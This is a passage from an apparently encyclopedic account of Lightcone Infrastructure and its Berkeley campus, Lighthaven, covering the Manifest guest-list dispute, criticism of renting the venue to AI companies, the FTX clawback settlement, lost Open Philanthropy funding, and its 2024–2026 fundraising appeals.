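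Habryka guesses that about 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in 2025 took place during events at Lighthaven. The figure can't be checked, but one donor's story illustrates what he means. The donor had an idea in one of the campus's nooks, developed it with friends in a larger room, and turned it into a podcast, a first LessWrong post and talks at three conferences. The donor also admitted to being exhausted and far behind on everything else, and said colleagues had started joking about all the time spent in Berkeley.

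### Manifest and its guest list

Manifest is a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. People from Manifold, a prediction-market website, organise the festival and rent Lighthaven for it. In June 2024, the festival led to a public argument about whom the organisers should invite.

Many of the objections concerned Richard Hanania, a political writer. In 2023 HuffPost reported that he had written for white-supremacist websites under a pseudonym more than a decade earlier. Hanania admitted it and said he now rejected those views. A week after the festival, the *Guardian* published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston alleging that events at Lighthaven gave a platform to people linked to scientific racism, the use of supposed science to rank races. The article also named several other Manifest guests and covered FTX's attempt to recover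 money from Lightcone.

Attendees disagreed about what the festival was like. One wrote anonymously on the EA Forum that they were dismayed by how many attendees were interested in eugenics or racial differences. Others hardly encountered these subjects during a weekend of talks about forecasting. These accounts could both be accurate, since the festival ran many sessions at once and attendees chose whom to spend time with. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, defended inviting people for their interesting ideas, even if others found some of their views repugnant.

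Supporters of open invitations argued that listening to someone doesn't mean agreeing with them. They also worried that organisers who give in to one campaign will face others, until they invite only people nobody objects to. They have some reason to fear this, since the community prides itself on having taken unpopular ideas seriously.

Critics replied that a guest list also affects who else comes. People who expect to hear strangers debate the intelligence of their own ethnic group may stay away, while people who enjoy such debates will be keener to attend. The organisers would then lose some points of view by trying to include others. High ratings from attendees can't show whether this happened, because people who stayed away won't have filled in a feedback form. Finding out would require a survey of people who considered going and decided against it.

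The critics' argument applies to Lightcone too, although Lightcone didn't choose the speakers. A landlord can reasonably leave the programme to its tenants, but Lightcone already judges what its tenants do when it decides who gets a discount. It rented the campus to Manifest again in 2025.

### Sam Altman and the price for AI companies

Mikhail Samin, an Inkhaven resident, used his first post of the residency, *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (Samin, 2025), to argue that people who want to improve the world as much as possible should not donate to Lightcone. He objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as a speaker. He also wrote that Habryka had told him he would let AI companies use the venue, perhaps at a higher price, to recruit people to make AI more capable.

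Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this. They had given money to a place whose purpose, according to its website, is to "help people think better and to improve humanity's long-term trajectory". Samin said he wouldn't donate to a Marriott hotel that hosted effective altruists one week and AI companies the next, however good the hotel was.

Habryka replied that Samin's account of the policy was "technically true" but that everything depended on the price. He might charge AI companies three or four times the usual cost of hosting an event, or more, and one such booking might pay for a large part of Lightcone's operations for many months. He accepted that this wouldn't satisfy someone who opposed dealing with these companies whatever the price, a position he found very odd. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would almost certainly lose more than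 it gained from the booking.

This last argument is weak, because a company would normally book only if it expected to gain more than it paid. If a recruiting event cost $60,000 to host, a fee of four times that would be $240,000. A LessWrong commenter has put the pay of a senior technical employee at OpenAI at about $900,000 a year, including shares, so a single good recruit might be worth the fee. Habryka would do better to argue that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the event would do harm. That is possible, but donors would have to trust Lightcone's judgement about the harm, and Samin's friends had given money because they thought the venue wouldn't make such trades.

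Samin's other complaints were mainly about how Habryka handles sensitive information. Habryka said that many of the claims about him and Lightcone were false and that the post felt like retaliation for a private disagreement. He had sent a long list of corrections to a draft, but Samin had only about two hours to address them before publishing. The post ended up with a karma of −60, and the most popular comment on it was that a daily writing sprint is a poor setting for accusations about someone's character. Samin conceded that he wasn't very happy with the post's quality but thought it more important to get the information out. A later version has a more neutral title, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, and keeps the complaint about Altman.

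### How visitors describe the campus

Lighthaven's admirers tend to compare it to other places. It reminded the biologist at LessOnline of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as a place where it's cool to write linear algebra or Elvish on the walls. A Manifest attendee called it a superb house party crossed with Disneyland. Platformer's *Inside the debate over AI consciousness* describes it as "somewhere between a WeWork and the Shire", the hobbits' homeland in Tolkien's novels.

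The best-known newspaper portrait of Lighthaven, Cade Metz's "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", is less friendly. Published in the *New York Times* in August 2025, it also covers the Secular Solstice, the rationalists' winter celebration. Eight days later Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, interviewed Metz. Among other criticisms, Davis told him that he had pushed the comparison with religion so hard that it was inappropriate in a news article (Davis 2025, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*).

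The comparison to religion has some basis, since the community has a seasonal ceremony and a list of virtues, and many of its members fear the end of the world. But calling their fear religious doesn't help a reader decide whether it is justified, because that depends on the arguments about AI.

In September 2026, the *San Francisco Standard* covered the subject of the second Eleos conference in a story on AI welfare in Berkeley. Three days later, the *Oakland Review of Books* published *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), a satirical account of a different event, for people afraid that AI would kill them. Thornton mocks the guests' soft hands, the expensive espresso machine and a courtyard that felt like a wedding "catered very quickly by children". The moderator spoke of 500 people, but Thornton put the audience at about 70. She found it strange that the speakers seemed to love AI as much as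 they feared it, and that they talked about it like the parents of a naughty toddler.

Posters around the buildings advertised a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to City Hall to demand a pause in AI development. Late in the evening, the moderator asked anyone sceptical of the danger to raise a hand. Thornton and her friend did, and were told to follow one of the panellists to another room. She thought this was meant to get rid of doubters, though it may have been an attempt to talk to them.

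## Funding, the FTX claim and the appeals to donors

Rent from the campus doesn't cover all of Lightcone's expenses. Until late 2022 most of its donations came from FTX's foundation, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Two years later only SFF of the three was still giving, and Lightcone had shrunk from an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million one. Since then it has depended mainly on individual donors.

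### The FTX grants and the clawback

FTX's money arrived between March and October 2022. Habryka says that Lightcone received about $4 million in grants and spent most of it on the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. One grant, $1.5 million for "General Support", came on 3 October, 39 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In July and August, FTX also made two payments totaling $1 million as a deposit for the Rose Garden Inn. It sent them to a title company, which holds a buyer's money until the sale closes.

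On 13 May 2024, FTX's bankruptcy managers sued Lightcone and CFAR for nearly $5 million in FTX's Delaware bankruptcy case, number 22-11068. PacerMonitor lists this clawback suit as one over "fraudulent transfer" under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, but the recipient needn't have done anything fraudulent. Under that section, a bankrupt company's managers can recover money the company paid out in the two years before its bankruptcy if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. A charity usually gives its donors nothing that creditors could use, so it may have to return a gift that it accepted innocently and has already spent.

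The managers also said they believed, but had yet to prove, that Lightcone had used a material part of the grants to buy and renovate the inn. Protos reported that, according to FTX, all $5 million had helped to pay for the inn. Habryka denied it. Tallinn's loan covered the whole purchase price, so Lightcone probably didn't use the grants to buy the building. It is less clear whether the grants helped pay for the renovation. The October grant came with few restrictions, and Lightcone had no money left after paying its renovation bills in early 2023. Even if Lightcone spent all the FTX money on office rent and programmers, this freed other money for the renovation.

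The managers called the deposit a loan that Lightcone had never repaid. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money and that the title company still had it. The sale had closed a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the title company tried to return the deposit, Lightcone's contacts at FTX were gone. If so, FTX was right that it hadn't got its money back, but it should have sought the money from the title company.

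Before the suit, Lightcone had offered about $700,000, or 17.5% of the grants, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. FTX rejected the offer without a counter-offer. Habryka said it exceeded the grant money Lightcone had not yet spent or committed when FTX collapsed. This is plausible, because at $8 million a year Lightcone would have spent about $850,000 in the 39 days after the October grant, leaving about $650,000 of that grant.

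A user of the EA Forum asked why Lightcone hadn't returned the money, since Habryka had often criticised effective altruism's part in the FTX disaster. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's main organisations, had paid back as much as it received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone couldn't afford to. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy refused and SFF gave barely enough for Lightcone's existing bills. He also admitted ignoring some of FTX's messages in 2023, while he spent months choosing a lawyer. Every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait. He came to think that following this advice was a mistake, and that "my lawyer told me so" is a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he didn't feel very guilty about it.

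Habryka thinks bankruptcy law treats charities unfairly. A 1998 law protects some donations by individuals, and he would extend it to donations by companies and foundations. Another user replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the law doesn't protect gifts from donors who were trying to defraud their creditors. If charities could keep such gifts, a failing company could give away money it owed to others. The user added that Lightcone had at least got some charitable work out of the grants, whereas FTX's victims got nothing.

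The two sides had settled by November 2024. Lightcone returned around half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees, according to its appeal that month, which Rufus Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. If those shares refer to the $4 million in grants, the settlement cost about $2 million and legal fees came to about $600,000.

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a company that works mainly for him, supplied $1.7 million towards the settlement. Of this, $1.29 million was an advance on his future donations, and the remaining $410,000 seems to have been a gift. To recover the advance, Tallinn now withholds half of each grant that SFF recommends he make to Lightcone. Lightcone will get its full grants again once SFF has recommended a total of $2.58 million.

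### The end of Open Philanthropy support

Pollock read a chart in the appeal as showing that Open Philanthropy had given Lightcone more than $8 million by late 2024. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures then withdrew from several areas of giving. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could no longer use the foundation's money for any project that did even a little "rationality community building", however strong the case for the project's other work.

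Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, confirmed the withdrawal. He wrote that because of it, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. The end of the grants is therefore poor evidence that Lightcone's work was bad. Even without the withdrawal, Open Philanthropy might not have funded all of that work, since Habryka says it had already cut its funding for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong.

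Good Ventures' reasons for withdrawing are less certain. Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation, and in December 2025 he wrote that it still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" covering Lightcone, though this is his inference. Good Ventures gave no such reason in its announcement. Pollock dismissed the announcement as public relations but could only guess that the trouble was fallout from FTX. Any such blacklist doesn't cover every dealing with Lightcone, since in 2026 Moskovitz was set to give money through Lightcone Commons, which charges donors a fee.

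Habryka also says that Open Philanthropy's staff consider Lightcone highly cost-effective. Rose, commenting publicly, was more cautious and called it reasonable for people who share Lightcone's goals to count it among their best options.

Other institutions haven't filled the gap. About half of SFF's recommenders usually have to recuse themselves when Lightcone applies, because they are friends with its staff. The EA Infrastructure Fund made a grant in 2025, but Habryka doubts that its new leaders will make another. Newer programmes from governments and AI companies pay for safety research but can't fund the forums and buildings researchers use. In 2023 Lightcone survived largely on gifts from individuals, including $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb and $100,000 from Scott Alexander. Habryka gave about $300,000 himself.

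### Where the money went in 2025

| 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1 million in loan interest | 3.6 |
| Lighthaven's income | 3.2 |
| Lighthaven's shortfall | 0.4 |
| LessWrong and other projects, after income | 1.7 |
| Loan interest deferred from 2024 | 1.0 |
| Total covered by donations | 3.1 |

Lighthaven came close to paying for itself, and its shortfall may turn out to be smaller than the table shows. Its costs included around $300,000 in property tax, from which Lightcone applied for an exemption in 2024. The authorities take two or three years to decide. If they grant the exemption, they will refund the tax Lightcone has paid in the meantime, which would reduce the 2025 shortfall to about $100,000.

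However, the deferred interest was also a cost of the campus. Adding it to the shortfall brings the campus's share to $1.4 million, or 45% of what donors paid for that year. In a year without deferred interest to pay, the same shortfall would be about a fifth of what donors paid for.

The campus's income has grown quickly. In its Manifund application, Lightcone reported $1.1 million from about the first nine months and expected $1.6 million over the next year. The campus earned twice that forecast in 2025, but $1.2 million of that came from MATS, which booked space for five months of the year and then decided to move its summer programme elsewhere. Habryka thinks the campus will earn more without MATS in the long run, because the programme paid less per day than almost any other client. For 2026 he expected income to rise by only $100,000 to $200,000.

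A LessWrong post from June 2026 was more optimistic. It projected $3.5 million for the year, enough to pay all the interest, but noted that few people had yet booked for the autumn. The post put Lighthaven's 2025 profit before interest at about $850,000, which was $150,000 short of the interest, whereas Lightcone's own accounts show a shortfall of $400,000. A critic on another forum suspected that the post had left out property tax, which would explain the difference.

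The same critic doubted that an 8% rise in income could raise profit by the necessary 18%. It could, because much of a venue's upkeep costs the same even when it is empty. Profit would rise by 18% if $150,000 of the extra $250,000 in income remained after paying for the extra events. These fixed costs also mean that a poor autumn would reduce profit just as sharply.

### The appeals of 2024 and 2025

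In its November 2024 appeal, Lightcone asked for $3 million. It expected a $1.9 million shortfall over the coming year and owed another $1 million in deferred interest. It raised just over $2 million, which was not enough to cover both the shortfall and the interest. A separate appeal on Manifund raised $82,005. Lightcone's fallback was to borrow against the house next door, which it owns outright and values at about $1 million. Commercial lenders dislike lending to charities and offered poor rates, but grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 meant that Lightcone did not need the loan.

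By December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It again aimed to raise $3 million, but it needed only $2 million to continue because it had no old interest to pay. The $2 million would include one major new project and one or two new employees. With $1.4 million it could survive by borrowing against the house next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps $40,000 in lost income. If it raised less, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down, sell Lighthaven and find a safe home for LessWrong's archive. He wasn't willing to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long run.

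SFF promised to match a share of the first $2.6 million that other donors gave. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, worth up to $650,000. Because Tallinn was withholding half, the match fell to 12.5%, or at most $325,000. The other half would go towards the $1.29 million, and Habryka expected a full match to come very close to clearing it.

By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), a page on the donation website Every.org, showed $1,457,155 raised, $57,155 above the level at which Lightcone had said it would close. The total may be higher, because some donors gave in other ways, such as through charities in Germany and Britain that let them claim tax relief. In August, Lightcone still listed the 2026 appeal as its official fundraiser on Every.org.

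One reader asked whether Lightcone would need rescuing every year or only until "the cavalry arrives", meaning Anthropic employees, many of whom hold valuable shares and plan to give away much of their wealth. In December 2025 Habryka estimated a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. He thought its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $20 billion a year later, though he expected them to find recipients for only about half of it.

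Lightcone doesn't say on its fundraising pages how much, if any, of this money has reached it. Habryka has conceded that Lightcone's fairly hostile stance towards the AI companies makes it an awkward choice to distribute their employees' wealth. That stance could also make those employees less willing to fund Lightcone itself.

### The case for giving and the objections

Many donors give to Lightcone because they have used what it makes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, first gave $3,000. He chose that amount so that the forum would have roughly enough money if every user followed the same policy. He added $30,000 when Lightcone raised less than he had expected, but guessed that money beyond the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid deep cuts would do more good elsewhere.

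Zvi Mowshowitz is more enthusiastic and ranks Lightcone first among the charities he has assessed. He discloses that he sits on CFAR's board, publishes on LessWrong and has long known everyone involved. Such ties are hard to avoid, because the people best placed to judge Lightcone tend to be its users and friends. Praise from outsiders is rarer and, because of these ties, more valuable.

One donor thought Lightcone was a good choice for people who don't know which kind of AI safety work is best, but he thought he could do better. In his made-up example, there are ten kinds of work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% more effective, so it is worth two points. If good policy work is worth five, a donor who can recognise it should fund it directly. The argument holds for anyone who is confident of picking something much better than average.

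Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave $10,000 with his wife, worried instead that Lightcone might have done more harm than good by making its forum so prominent. He thought humanity's future might depend on whether the people in power take AI risk seriously, and that this might depend on whom they associate with it. They might be persuaded by eminent professors but put off by "nerdy weirdos" on a forum. Kokotajlo considered net harm a real possibility but gave anyway, partly because he rated Lightcone's honesty so highly.

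Mikhail Samin trusts Lightcone much less. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would work together, then immediately asked him to use the information only for that purpose. A week later Habryka refused. He had already told some people and hadn't agreed to any conditions before hearing the plans, though he said he wouldn't make the plans public. Samin thinks a trustworthy partner should avoid harming people who confide in him, even if he hasn't promised to beforehand. Samin also asked Lightcone for a policy on when staff may read private messages on LessWrong, because a friend feared Habryka could use their messages.

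Habryka's rule at least lets people protect themselves if they know it and ask first. Samin didn't, and he never said publicly what the plans were, so readers couldn't judge how much harm sharing them had done. The episode gives people a reason to be careful about what they tell Habryka, but it matters less to someone who only wants the forum to stay online.

Samin thought that running and moderating a website, and even adding new features, shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another reader estimated that LessWrong was spending about $1,000 a year on each committed user, while the Something Awful forums are funded by a one-time fee of $10 to $25. The reader had relied on a misleading chart, which showed monthly averages of weekly figures. Habryka said that about 10,000 people log in each month and 230,000 visit. At $1 million a year, that is $100 for each person who logs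 in, or a little over $4 per visitor.

Most of the money spent on LessWrong pays for staff. The 2025 budget put hosting and software subscriptions for the site at $120,000 and six core staff at $1.4 million. Habryka expected about 65% of the staff's work to go into LessWrong, which comes to $910,000. A donor who thinks LessWrong is too expensive is in effect objecting to the number of people working on it or to their pay.

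A pseudonymous reader asked whether Lightcone had considered halving its salaries, which seemed to average $230,000. Habryka answered that it had done so for the previous six to eight months, and that he had given up his own pay entirely. Someone else pointed out that the $230,000 included payroll taxes and health insurance. Habryka didn't think the cuts could last, because his staff could earn about three times as much elsewhere and he would lose some of them. The pseudonymous reader also suggested charging regular clients nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose the venue altogether if Lightcone went bankrupt. Habryka had already said he expected to raise prices.

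Others doubted that more programming would improve the forum. One researcher who used LessWrong every day called it a clear success but found the pages increasingly busy, and thought some planned features, such as a text editor with a built-in language model, might make the site worse. Habryka replied that without steady development the site would probably die within three or four years, as the first LessWrong nearly had. The original site's administrators had kept the servers on and fixed bugs but were slow to adapt it to mobile phones. He expected that LessWrong would have to adapt to chatbots in a similar way, and guessed that 15% to 20% of its new users already came through them.

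The researcher became more optimistic about paying for development. But the first LessWrong is a weak precedent, because it also lost its two best-known writers, and better software might not have kept them.

Several donors would rather fund only part of Lightcone. One wanted to support Lighthaven but not LessWrong, arguing that the forum draws writers away from their own blogs and that giving some users' votes more weight encourages groupthink. Samin would rather thank Lightcone for the website than fund the campus, because Lightcone is willing to rent the campus to AI companies. A donation to Lightcone supports both projects, and the same generalists work on them.

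Separating the campus from the forum would be difficult. If Lightcone sold the campus, repaying the $20 million loan would probably use up the proceeds, leaving nothing for the forum. Lightcone would no longer have to cover the campus's yearly shortfall, but it would still have to raise $1.7 million a year for the forum and its other projects, or do less.
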